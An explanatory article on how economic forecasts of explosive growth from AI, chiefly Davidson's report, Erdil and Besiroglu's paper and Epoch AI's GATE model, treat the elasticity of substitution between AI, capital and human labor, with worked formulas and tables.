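# How forecasts of explosive growth from AI treat substitution between AI and human labor

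## What substitutability means in a growth model

Economists use growth models to describe how an economy turns inputs, chiefly capital (machines, buildings, computers) and labor, into output, and how part of that output goes into making more inputs. For about 150 years, output per person in the richest countries has grown by roughly 2% a year. Some forecasters argue that advanced AI could make total world output grow by 30% a year or more. Growth in their models depends heavily on how easily machines can replace people, and how easily the work that machines do well can make up for the work that they don't.

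Three works develop the argument with explicit formulas. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson asked whether economics gives good reason to rule out such growth before 2100. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that wanted to check its own forecasts of powerful AI. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu weighed three arguments that AI could speed up growth about tenfold against nine objections. Both worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI later published *GATE* (2025), a simulation model that projects the path of output from users' assumptions about computing power, automation and investment. Open Philanthropy also supported Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, and Davidson commented on it, so the works are not independent of one another.

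Davidson defines "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Erdil and Besiroglu also require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a crash does not count. Output doubles in a little over two and a half years at 30% growth, compared with more than 23 years at 3%, which is close to the present rate.

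### From an elasticity to a formula

Suppose a firm cleans offices with both cleaners and floor-scrubbing machines. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of a machine, the firm shifts toward machines. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which the ratio of machines to cleaners then rises, so σ is 0.5 if the ratio rises by 0.5% and 2 if it rises by 2%. For cars and drivers in an ordinary taxi firm, σ is near zero, since a second car is no use to a driver who already has one. For water from two equally good wells, σ is infinite, and buyers take whichever is cheaper.

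Economists call two inputs gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. Perfect substitutes, like the two wells, replace each other at a fixed rate without limit, which is a much stronger condition than σ above one.

To put σ into a model, economists need a production function, a formula that gives output for any quantities of the inputs. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function has the same σ at every mix of inputs:

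Y = A[aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K capital and L labor. A stands for the level of technology, and a, a number between zero and one, sets the weight of capital. The exponent ρ (rho) is the substitution parameter, and it carries the same information as σ:

ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, or equally σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

So σ = 1/2 gives ρ = −1, σ = 1/3 gives ρ = −2, and σ = 2 gives ρ = 1/2. Complements have a negative ρ, substitutes have a positive ρ, and perfect substitutes have ρ = 1. At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, but as ρ approaches zero the function approaches the simpler Cobb–Douglas function, Y = AK^a L^(1−a), which economists use widely.

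### What happens as capital grows without limit

Suppose that the number of workers and the level of technology stay fixed while capital keeps growing. How far can output rise?

With σ below one, ρ is negative, so K^ρ is one divided by a positive power of K. As K grows, that term shrinks to zero and the bracket comes down to (1 − a)L^ρ. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives the limit:

Y → A(1 − a)^(1/ρ) L

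Output approaches a ceiling proportional to the number of workers, and more investment cannot raise that ceiling. Davidson gives the example of laptops. Handing out more laptops raises output at first, but eventually nobody is left to use another one.

With σ above one, ρ lies between zero and one, and it helps to take K outside the bracket:

Y = AK[a + (1 − a)(L/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As capital K grows while labor L stays fixed, L/K goes to zero. Because ρ is positive, (L/K)^ρ also goes to zero, so for large K, output Y is approximately A a^(1/ρ) K. Output is then nearly proportional to capital, and doubling the machines roughly doubles output even with no additional workers.

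If A and L are 1 and a is 1/2, output is 1 in every case when K is 1, but the cases diverge quickly as K grows.

| Capital K | Output, σ = 1/2 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 10,000 | just under 2 | 100 | 2,550 |

The dividing line is at σ = 1 algebraically because ρ changes sign there. There is also an economic reason, which follows from the definition of σ. When capital becomes plentiful, its price falls relative to wages. If σ is below one, the price falls by a larger percentage than the quantity rises, so capital's share of income shrinks. If σ is above one, the price falls by a smaller percentage than the quantity rises, so capital's share grows. In a competitive economy, that share also measures how much an extra 1% of capital adds to output. At K = 100 in the example, capital's share is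 about 1% with σ = 1/2, 50% with σ = 1 and 91% with σ = 2, so an extra 1% of capital adds about 0.01%, 0.5% or 0.91% to output.

The same example shows why σ above one falls well short of perfect substitution. If K and L both start at 1, σ = 2, and the whole workforce leaves, output returns to its old level once capital reaches 4. Replacing the first half of the workers takes 0.67 units of capital, and replacing the second half takes 2.33, because each further worker is harder to replace. With perfect substitutes, replacing either half would take 0.5 units. With σ at or below one, no amount of capital would be enough, since output without labor is zero.

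### Inputs that investment can and cannot increase

So far we have assumed that capital grows. In an actual economy, new capital has to come out of output, which is why the two limits matter for growth. Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of the input, as it does for capital. Growth models usually write the yearly change in capital as sY − δK, where s is the share of output invested and δ (delta) is the share of the capital stock that wears out.

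If s is 25% and δ is 5% in the example above, capital initially grows at 20% a year in all three economies. With σ = 1/2, growth stops when capital reaches 9 and output reaches 1.8, because all investment then goes into replacing worn-out machines. With σ = 1, growth stops when capital reaches 25 and output reaches 5. With σ = 2, growth never stops, but its rate falls toward 1.25% a year.

That last figure is a useful warning. An elasticity above one allows investment alone to sustain growth, but it doesn't make the growth fast. The long-run rate is sA a^(1/ρ) − δ, and to reach 30% with the same saving and wear, A would have to be 5.6 instead of 1. (If A itself keeps improving, the growth rate keeps climbing too, as Davidson shows with a model from the economist William Nordhaus.)

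For most of history, human labor was probably accumulable too, because more output meant more food, and more food meant more surviving children. By Davidson's account, that link broke in developed countries around 1880, when birth rates began to fall even as incomes rose. Since then, extra output has made people richer and better educated without increasing their number, whereas firms can still use it to buy more machines.

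In today's economy, capital grows with investment but labor does not. In their literature review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) use estimates by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues to put the current elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at or below one. If that is right, labor is the scarcer input and limits output. Growth has continued because technology keeps raising what each worker can produce, by about 2% a year in rich countries. For Trammell and Korinek, the central question about AI is whether it will make capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own.

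### Three elasticities under one name

"AI can substitute for human labor" may refer to any of three elasticities, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge what must be true for a forecast to hold.

The within-task elasticity measures how well an AI system can substitute for a person on the same task, such as translating a contract. The capital–labor elasticity, the σ in the formula above, applies to the whole economy. The between-task elasticity measures how well more output from one task makes up for less from another. Davidson gives the example of a cheese sandwich, which takes bread, cheese and someone to put them together. Even if machines bake perfectly, more bread doesn't make up for a lack of assembly, so assembly becomes the bottleneck, the essential task that limits total output. This elasticity depends on preferences as well as technology, since the bottleneck would vanish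 if people were content to eat the bread and cheese separately.

Part of the confusion arises because a model can count the same machine as either labor or capital. Davidson does both. One version counts AI robots as labor, so total labor is human labor plus AI labor. The elasticity of substitution between the two within a task is then infinite, and investment can increase the labor supply again. The other version counts AI as capital and represents the change as a rise in the capital–labor elasticity from below one to above one. *GATE* counts AI as labor, though Epoch AI acknowledges that this is a metaphor, since AI runs on computing equipment, which firms accumulate much like other capital.

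The three works fill in the elasticities as follows.

| Elasticity | Davidson | Erdil and Besiroglu | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a task, AI and worker | Infinite in the "AI robot" scenario; above one is enough to automate a task in the task-based model | Infinite: human and digital workers form one labor stock | Infinite in automated tasks; AI contributes nothing to the others |
| Capital and labor, whole economy | Differs by model; a rise above one is often the crucial condition | One (Cobb–Douglas), with AI counted as labor | One (Cobb–Douglas), with AI counted as labor |
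| Between tasks | Below one, no single figure | Below one; 1/2 in the main example | Below one; about 0.61 by default, adjustable from 0.17 to 0.83 |

All three works thus combine perfect substitution within a task with complementarity between tasks, and the two assumptions are compatible. In *GATE*, the work done on an automated task is the number of human workers plus the number of "digital workers", each defined as enough computing to match one person at that task. By default, one digital worker requires 10^15 computer operations a year in the easiest task and 10^24 in the hardest. *GATE* then combines the outputs of all the tasks in a CES function with a negative ρ.

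In a two-task version with equal weights and σ = 1/2, one person bakes and one assembles. Adding 99 digital bakers multiplies the baking by 100, but total output rises only from 1 to 1.98, the same increase as when capital rose to 100 beside a fixed workforce. Output rises further if the human baker moves to assembly. So an economist can accept that AI will match people perfectly at every task it takes on and still doubt explosive growth, because the tasks it leaves to people may limit output.

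The elasticity in the capital–labor row matters less once firms can buy digital workers as well as machines. Investment can then increase both inputs together, and doubling both doubles output whatever the elasticity between them. This is why Erdil and Besiroglu can keep that elasticity at one and still get explosive growth when AI can do all work.

The between-task figure matters more, but the evidence for it is indirect. Erdil and Besiroglu, like *GATE*, use estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor in its place. Those estimates come from Michael Knoblach, Martin Roessler and Patrick Zwerschke, who put the elasticity in the United States at 0.45 to 0.87, or a ρ of about −1.2 to −0.15. The default in *GATE*, −0.65, is roughly the midpoint.

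The swap is harmless in the special case where machines do a fixed set of tasks and people do all the rest. Replacing labor with capital then just means replacing some tasks' output with other tasks' output, so the two elasticities are equal. But firms also hand tasks over to machines when wages rise, and an estimate that covers enough years to include this switching will be higher than the elasticity between tasks. The true between-task elasticity could then be below the borrowed range, which would make the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck than either work assumes by default.

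## The case for explosive growth when AI can do all work

If AI can do every task, human labor is no longer a bottleneck, so it hardly matters how well one task's output can substitute for another's. Growth then depends on how fast investment can add AI workers and how much each of them produces. This is the most favorable case for explosive growth. Davidson discusses it at length, as do Erdil and Besiroglu.

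### AI robots as extra workers

Davidson imagines that Google announces a robot tomorrow that can do anything a human worker can, at a lower cost. Firms could then expand the labor supply by building robots. Some of the robots would do research, their ideas would raise output, and firms could use the extra output to build more robots. Before about 1880, more output supported a larger population, whose ideas raised output further. Davidson thinks this is the same feedback loop, and that it explains why growth sped up over most of history.

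Growth speeds up in this loop because any number of factories can use the same idea at once. Copying every factory and its workforce doubles output without any new ideas. If technology also doubles, output quadruples. Each unit of machines and AI workers then produces twice as much as before, so investing the same share of output makes their number grow about twice as fast.

### AI as capital with σ above one

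In Davidson's other route to explosive growth, AI counts as capital and raises σ above one, which he notes is a weaker condition than perfect substitution.

With technology fixed, growth tends toward the long-run rate given earlier, s·A·a^(1/ρ) − δ, where A·a^(1/ρ) is the yearly output of one unit of capital when human labor contributes almost nothing. If saving is 20% and depreciation 5%, growth of 30% requires 1.75 units of output per unit of capital, since 20% of 1.75 is 35%, which leaves 30% after depreciation. In 2019 the United States produced about $21 trillion with a capital stock that Erdil and Besiroglu put at about $70 trillion, a ratio of 0.3. At that ratio, the formula gives growth of 1% a year, and only 25% even if the economy invested all its output. The ratio for capital alone would be lower than 0.3, because that figure includes what people contribute.

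So something else has to raise the output of capital about sixfold. Steady technical progress could do it, but going from 0.3 to 1.75 would take almost 90 years at 2% a year, and between 18 and 19 years at 10%. Trammell and Korinek give a reason to expect faster progress in the productivity of capital. As long as labor is the scarce input, developers profit most from technology that makes workers more productive. Once machines can replace workers, developers profit more from making the machines more productive. With perfect substitutes, A in their model is the number of machines one machine can build in a year.

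Natural resources complicate this a little. Trammell and Korinek work through a case in which land earns a fixed 5% of income and full automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95%. Long-run growth is then 20 times the rate of technical progress, compared with 1.5 times before, so progress of 1.5% a year would eventually give 30% growth. To grow that fast, the economy would need to produce 1.75 units of output per unit of capital, and reaching that ratio from today's would take more than a century at 1.5% a year. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which Davidson discusses, growth rises from 4.3% to 45%, but Hanson assumes that the productivity of computers doubles every two years.

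In an appendix, Davidson concedes that even AI robots would not bring explosive growth in a plain CES model with an elasticity of substitution (σ) above one. The case for explosive growth therefore needs either a research feedback loop or very cheap AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu model each of these, and both models assume that AI fully replaces human workers.

### When AI workers also do research

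In the model with research, output is Y = AK^β. K now counts machines and AI workers together, and β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. Technology improves according to

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) I^λ

where I is research spending. A larger φ means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly as technology advances, and a λ below one means that extra spending in the same year is partly wasted. In steady growth, each 1% of growth in research spending yields λ/φ percent of growth in technology. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates if

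λ/φ + β > 1

Suppose output, investment and research spending all grow by 10% a year. In Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy, λ/φ is about 0.32, so technology grows by 3.2%. If β is 1, the growth of K adds another 10 percentage points, and output grows by 13.2%. Growth has sped up from 10%, and it speeds up again in the next round. If β is 0.68, the two contributions add up to 10% and growth holds steady. If β is below 0.68, growth slows. The same arithmetic fits the last century reasonably well, because β is about 0.3 when only machines can accumulate, which leaves β + λ/φ far below 1.

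Once labor can accumulate too, β seems likely to be well above 0.68, the threshold for accelerating growth. The factory-copying argument puts β at 1, and inputs that nobody can copy, such as land, lower it. Trammell and Korinek put the income share of natural resources below 5%, which would leave β at about 0.95. But a β above the threshold implies only that growth would accelerate, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the acceleration could stop before growth reaches 30%. They also leave some room for theories in which institutions, more than ideas, drive growth.

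The effect on growth depends on which work AI takes over. With Bloom's data, Davidson's conditions for lasting acceleration are met by a good margin if AI can replace people in both research and production, but not if it can replace them only in research. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automating production alone would sharply raise growth, while the effect of automating research alone is ambiguous.

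### When AI workers are cheap

Erdil and Besiroglu's other model has no technical progress at all. Output is Y = AL^0.7 K^0.3 with A fixed, L includes AI workers, and firms divide their investment between AI workers and other capital. If c is the cost of an AI worker, growth reaches 30% a year when

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

The estimate of c is about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and a figure of 10^15 operations per second for the human brain from a report by Joseph Carlsmith. The required saving rate is then about 20%, which is ordinary for Western countries and low for East Asia.

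The ratio could rise this far from 0.3 because AI workers would produce so much relative to their cost. In this model, an average US worker adds about $90,000 a year to output, so an AI worker that does the same for $15,000 pays for itself in two months. The return falls as AI workers multiply, but it levels off at about $1.50 of output a year per dollar of capital. Investing 20% of that output would increase capital by 30% a year, ignoring depreciation, as the formula does.

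The result is very sensitive to c. The table applies the formula to other costs.

| Cost of an AI worker | What it stands for | Growth at 20% saving | Saving needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Main estimate | 30% | 20% |
| $37,500 | Three years of chips and energy | 16% | 38% |
| $115,000 | Main estimate plus a $100,000 robot | 7% | 83% |
| $150,000 | High estimate of the brain's computing | 6% | 100% |

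The $37,500 row corrects an apparent mistake in Erdil and Besiroglu's cost figure. Their footnote describes a $30,000 chip that uses $30,000 of energy over three years and matches about 1.6 brains. That comes to about $37,500 per AI worker over three years, or $12,500 a year. Their $15,000 is therefore a yearly cost, but the model treats c as the price of a lasting asset. They also calculate that depreciation of about 30% a year would double the required saving rate, to 40% at their original $15,000 cost.

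Erdil and Besiroglu caution that estimates of how much computing the brain does are very uncertain. With the high estimate, 10^16 operations per second, they consider explosive growth unlikely at 2023 prices. They also leave out robots, although an industrial welding robot costs on the order of $100,000, and they ignore the chance that heavy demand would drive up the price of computing. Other factors make explosive growth more likely. They expect the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, which would cut the cost of an AI worker from $150,000 to $15,000 in a little over eight years. Developers can also copy their best system as often as they like, and software may come to need less computing than a brain does. Erdil and Besiroglu do not strongly endorse the calculation, and that seems right. It gives good reason to think 30% growth is possible without new technology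 in production, but the result depends on a cost that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

### Whether more machines would mean more output

Both models assume that more AI workers and machines produce more of what people want. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones doubts this even for tasks that AI does entirely. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster, and the extra traffic might slow everyone down. Faster travel requires invention. Jones sees the same difficulty in mending a broken bone or serving a good meal. He also doubts that AI could speed up invention enough, because research needs experiments, and an AI that needs a larger particle collider has to wait for somebody to build it.

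Davidson replied that output could grow a great deal with only the goods that already exist. World output per person is about $10,000 a year, and some people consume more than $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would multiply output by 100, and doing so over 18 years would take growth of about 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu respond to a similar worry with much the same argument, which they say holds if natural resources don't run short. Jones was not persuaded, because poor countries already fail to use technology that exists elsewhere, often because of weak property rights, corruption or conflict, and he had seen no argument that AI would fix those problems. Davidson countered that a shortage of skilled labor explains part of the gap, and that AI could supply the skills.

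The reply works much better for some goods than for others. Rich people buy more tutoring, medical care and living space than others do, and AI workers could plausibly supply much of that, but rich people still sit in the same traffic as everyone else. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth becomes much harder if AI cannot speed up research. Jones's objection therefore weakens the model without technical progress the most, and the research model withstands it only if AI can invent quickly as well as produce cheaply.

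### Signs of substitution in US data

If machines were already becoming good enough substitutes for people, national statistics might show it. William Nordhaus looked for such signs in US data up to 2014, in a paper that Davidson summarizes. He ran seven tests, covering productivity, real wages, capital's share of income, and the price and quantity of capital. Five were negative. The other two showed the economy moving toward explosive growth, but so slowly that simple extrapolation put it near 2100. Data on information technology alone were slightly more favorable to explosive growth, but still did not suggest it would come in the next few decades. Because of these results, Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040, but not his probability for the second half of the century.

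In 2021, Davidson put capital's share of income at about 40%, up by 5% over 20 years. In one of his models that includes research, growth starts to accelerate when that share passes 75%. Even if the 5% rise means five percentage points, the share would take 140 years to reach 75% at that pace.

A rising capital share would not settle the matter, however. In a CES function where technology can improve either input, the ratio of capital's share to labor's share is

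[a/(1 − a)] × (effective capital / effective labor)^ρ

Effective capital and effective labor are the quantities of each multiplied by their productivity. Suppose capital's share of income is 40%. It rises to 44% if the elasticity of substitution σ is 1/2 and effective labor grows by 20% relative to effective capital, or if σ is 2 and effective capital grows by 44% relative to effective labor. The same change in shares is therefore consistent with capital and labor being complements (σ < 1) or substitutes (σ > 1), and only separate evidence on productivity can distinguish the two. Firms with more power to set prices can also take a larger share of income with no change in σ.

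Growth can also be rapid while labor's share of income stays constant. This can happen in an economy Trammell and Korinek describe, where machines build machines without human help but consumer goods still need human labor in Cobb–Douglas proportions. They regard this as an edge case.

The shift to full substitution may also be hard to foresee from the statistics. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, firms can build robots that do all human work but don't build them while wages are low relative to the cost of a robot. Once wages have risen enough, firms start building them, and capital and labor become perfect substitutes at the margin. With the US figures used above, that happens when such a robot costs less than about $1 million. Full replacement could therefore become profitable at a cost far above the $15,000 that gives 30% growth, so AI might displace many workers without growth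 coming close to explosive.

### How likely the two works think it is

Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century at about 30%. That figure is in his guide to the appendices. His main text says more than 10%, which he explains in Appendix G is a floor he is confident about. Both figures account for the chance that advanced AI does not arrive. He gives a 45% chance that by 2080 there will be a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any job a top professional could do remotely. He chose 2080 because growth might need a couple of decades to build up. Given such AI, he puts 80% on a tendency toward explosive growth and 75% on no unforeseen bottleneck preventing it, or 60% combined. Multiplying 45% by 60% gives 27%, and a small allowance for explosive growth without such AI brings the total to about 30%. He adds that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%.

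Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", which means 33% to 66% on their scale. In their discussion, this estimate is conditional on AI that can do most or all tasks, although their introduction words it as the probability of both the automation and the growth. They also describe Davidson's 30% as conditional, but his appendix contradicts this. His conditional estimate is 60%, so the two works roughly agree on how likely explosive growth would be if AI could do all work.

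Jones declined to give a number but called 30% annual growth "very unlikely". He found it more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, which would still multiply output almost 14 times.

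## How far output rises when some tasks stay human

Economists often use a model from Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) to study what happens if AI takes over most tasks but leaves some to people. The two Joneses are Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, and Charles (Chad) Jones.

In the model, output depends on a large number of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1:

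Y = A(∫ X_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

X_i is the amount of work done on task i, and the integral adds up all the tasks. A negative ρ makes the tasks gross complements. One worker produces one unit of any task. Once firms can automate a task, one machine also produces one unit. If β is the share of automated tasks and firms spread machines and workers evenly, each automated task gets K/β machines and each remaining task gets L/(1 − β) workers. The formula becomes

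Y = A[β^(1−ρ) K^ρ + (1 − β)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As long as β stays the same, this is a CES function of capital and labor with σ below one, so output approaches a ceiling of A(1 − β)^((1−ρ)/ρ) L as capital accumulates. Automating more tasks raises the ceiling because the same workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. But if automation then stops, the result is a level effect, a one-time rise in output that speeds up growth only while it is happening.

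Lasting growth from automation therefore requires firms to keep automating. With σ = 1/2, the ceiling on output is proportional to 1/(1 − β)², so automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year raises output by about 2% a year. Growth of 30% a year would require automating about 12% of the remaining tasks every year and building machines fast enough to do them. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, the automated share approaches 100%, yet labor still earns about two-thirds of all income, because automated goods become so cheap that most spending goes to the few things that still need workers. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease.

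History offers some evidence that σ between broad kinds of work is below one, but it doesn't show how far below. Farming employed 80% to 90% of American workers in the 18th century (Benjamin Jones, *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, 2026). It now employs less than 2%, and real income per worker is about 25 times higher. Computers have improved even faster than farm machinery, but business investment in computers and software has peaked at around 4% of GDP. If food and computing were good substitutes for everything else, people would have shifted their spending toward them as they became cheaper.

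### Why a bottleneck might not prevent explosive growth

Davidson accepts that a few human tasks could prevent explosive growth, but he sees several ways this might be avoided. One is that AI might take over a larger fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. In his example, it takes over half in the first year, two-thirds of the rest in the second and three-quarters of the rest in the third, which leaves 50%, then 17%, then 4%. With σ = 1/2 and unlimited machines, output would rise 4-fold, 9-fold and 16-fold in those years. In practice firms have to build the machines, so Davidson notes that growth cannot stay above sA − δ, its rate under full automation. Growth can therefore keep accelerating only if technology also makes the machines more productive.

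Firms might also reorganize work so that they no longer need the human task. Grocers once fetched goods for each customer from behind a counter. Supermarkets removed that task without automation by letting customers fetch the goods themselves. The model handles such changes badly because its list of tasks is fixed, and adding a new task to the list can only lower output. Davidson credits Trammell and Korinek with noticing this weakness.

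Finally, growth might surge before human work limits it. Davidson imagines that human carers eventually limit output. Suppose they do 10% of all work, their number stays the same and σ is 1/2. If AI multiplies all other work by 10, total output rises 5.3-fold and carers' share of spending rises from 10% to 53%. Another tenfold increase in other work raises output by only 74%, and carers then receive 92% of spending. Most of the possible gain comes early, while people still spend much of their money on other things.

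### The size of the gain

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how large such a surge could be. Let every task start with one unit of work, so that output is A. AI then becomes infinitely productive on all tasks except a share f. Because ρ is negative, infinity raised to the power ρ is zero, and the automated tasks drop out of the sum. If workers stay in their old tasks, each remaining task still has one unit of work, and output is

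Y = A(f × 1^ρ)^(1/ρ) = A f^(1/ρ)

If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/f units of work, and output is

Y = A[f × (1/f)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = A f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

This is the ceiling in Aghion and colleagues' model, with f in place of 1 − β. Moving workers into the remaining tasks (labor reallocation) multiplies the gain by a further 1/f.

With f = 10% and ρ = −1, output rises 10-fold if workers keep to their original tasks and 100-fold if they all move to the tasks that stay human. With f = 25% and ρ = −2, it rises 2-fold without reallocation and 8-fold with it. At 30% annual growth, a 100-fold rise takes about 17.6 years, an 8-fold rise about 8 years, and a doubling only 2.6 years. The second case therefore allows just a short burst of explosive growth if workers don't move.

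Erdil and Besiroglu draw different conclusions from that less favorable case, f = 25% with σ = 1/3, depending on how long the transition would take. They find it quite plausible that these values would block explosive growth if unreliable AI needs human supervisors, but argue that the same values would still produce it if the constraint is people's preference for human-made services and the change takes less than a decade. An 8-fold rise in output means average growth of 30% a year over 8 years, 23% over 10 years and only 5% over 40 years. Making AI reliable enough to work unsupervised could take decades, but if AI can already do everything and only people's tastes limit its use, the rest of the transition could be quick.

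Average growth can understate how fast output rises near the end, because each newly automated task adds more to output when few human tasks remain. If σ is 1/3, AI takes over 5 percentage points of all tasks each year and workers move immediately to the remaining tasks, going from no automation to 75% takes 15 years, and annual growth rises from 8% in the first year to 31% in the last. At one percentage point a year, growth peaks at about 6%. Even the 100-fold case would peak at about 21% at that pace. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that long delays are possible and regard the argument from partial automation as weaker than their arguments from full automation.

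The calculation holds technology A fixed. AI could also speed up research, but research has bottlenecks too. Aghion and colleagues apply the same task model to the production of ideas and find that, if human researchers remain essential, a single round of automation usually raises the level of technology without permanently speeding up its growth. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones models the gain in any field as depending on the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. If λ/φ is 0.32, as in Bloom and colleagues' US data, even a 100-fold increase in effective research would eventually raise technology only about 4.4-fold.

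### Whether displaced workers move

In his exchange with Davidson, Benjamin Jones said that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%, "taking the usual bottleneck parameter". Davidson replied that a standard value for that parameter is ρ = −1/2, or σ = 2/3, which gives a 4-fold rise.

Davidson's answer matches the formula without reallocation, since 0.5^(1/ρ) is 4 when ρ is −1/2. The same formula gives Jones's 50% rise only if ρ is about −1.71, or σ about 0.37. Jones took his figure from a calculation for another paper, but he named neither the paper nor his value of σ. If workers can move to the remaining tasks, no value of σ gives 50%, because the displaced half of the workforce would double the work done on those tasks and output would at least double, even with σ at zero. With Davidson's σ, it would rise 8-fold. Jones may have had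 in mind tasks that machines already do, where better AI would free no workers. Output growing 30% a year would reach Jones's limit in about a year and a half and the 8-fold limit in about eight years.

With f = 10%, nine workers in ten have to change tasks. The decline of farm work shows that an economy can manage such a shift, but it took about two centuries. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that most task models assume displaced workers find other work at once. Real workers go through unemployment and often lack the skills for the jobs that are left. Benjamin Jones makes a similar point about the Captain Swing riots of 1830, when English farm laborers destroyed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. Areas with more alternative employment had few riots or none. This complicates the case for explosive growth, because rapid automation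 makes 30% growth more likely but gives workers less time to move.

The remaining tasks may also get harder once AI does the others. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. People may be better at debugging code they wrote themselves. If debugging an AI's code takes programmers twice as long as debugging their own, the programmer produces no more than before, even though the AI writes code instantly. The formula for partial automation rules this out because it treats a worker's productivity at each task as independent of who does the others.

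### How strong the bottleneck is

How far output rises when some tasks stay human depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for σ, but Knoblach and colleagues estimated that range for substitution between capital and labor. The two elasticities match only while the set of automated tasks stays the same. Aghion and colleagues' model shows how large the error from using one for the other can be when firms automate more tasks.

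In the model, the ratio of capital's income to labor's income is

[β/(1 − β)]^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1/3 and capital per worker doubles. If the automated share of tasks, β, stays the same, the ratio of capital income to labor income falls to a quarter of its old value. If β rises from 50% to 60%, the ratio falls by only 16%. An economist who overlooked the extra automation would infer a σ of about 0.8. If 10% of tasks stay human (f = 10%) and workers move into them from the automated tasks, that mistake would raise the predicted gain in output from 32-fold to more than 100,000-fold.

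Estimates of the capital–labor elasticity also differ. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite a study by Karabarbounis and Neiman that puts it above one and a study by Oberfield and Raval that puts it below one. They attribute much of the difference to method, including whether a study assumes that changes in technology are unrelated to changes in prices. They also warn that an estimate for the whole economy may be a poor guide to particular firms or industries. Even if each firm needs workers and machines in fixed proportions, so that σ is zero inside the firm, the economy as a whole can behave as if σ were one.

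Publication bias, the tendency for some results to reach print more easily than others, may have inflated the published figures. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, whose estimates Trammell and Korinek use, found an average elasticity of 0.9 in the published literature. After they corrected for publication bias and two weaknesses in the methods, the average fell to 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu call σ = 1/3 conservative, but on that evidence it is close to a central estimate. Chad Jones uses an elasticity of 0.2 between tasks, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post that disputes how much such bottlenecks will limit growth.

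Even if economists agreed on today's elasticity, the formula would apply it to every mix of inputs, while the data cover only mixes that economies have used. An economy with a thousand times as much automated work per person would be far outside that range. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply to a forecast that divides the economy into remote and non-remote work, likewise argues that today's aggregate elasticity cannot show whether a bottleneck exists.

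### How productive AI has to be

The table shows the factor by which output would rise with f = 10%. The last column assumes that AI does 100 times as much work on each automated task as people did before, instead of assuming infinite productivity.

| σ | Basis | Infinite AI, workers stay | Infinite AI, workers move | 100 times the work, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Chad Jones, as reported by Bayesian Investor | 1.8 | 18 | 18 |
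| 0.3 | Gechert and colleagues, corrected | 2.7 | 27 | 26 |
| 0.45 | Low end of Erdil and Besiroglu's range | 6.6 | 66 | 46 |
| 2/3 | Davidson's reply to Benjamin Jones | 100 | 1,000 | 68 |
| 0.87 | High end of Erdil and Besiroglu's range | 4.9 million | 49 million | 76 |

The figures in the millions come from assuming infinite productivity. When σ is close to one, the bottleneck is so weak that output keeps rising until AI does an astronomical amount of work. If automated work increases only 100-fold, total output can rise at most 100-fold, because it can't grow by more than the task that grows most. The choice of σ then matters much less, and the gains range from 18-fold to 76-fold. Even the smallest of these gains would allow more than a decade of 30% growth, provided that workers move between tasks.

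Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that even with full automation, output can rise at most 10-fold if AI adds only nine times the existing work on each task. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labor force. Firms would have to build more and better chips to raise that number.

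### Which tasks stay human

Erdil and Besiroglu also admit that they have no good information about f. The model starts with equal amounts of work on every task, so f is best understood as a share of current work rather than a share of listed tasks. A task counts toward f if AI cannot do it, or if running the AI costs as much as hiring a person. They see no obvious reason within this argument why f should be below 25%. With σ = 1/2 and reallocation, output rises 16-fold if f is 25%, 100-fold if it is 10% and 400-fold if it is 5%.

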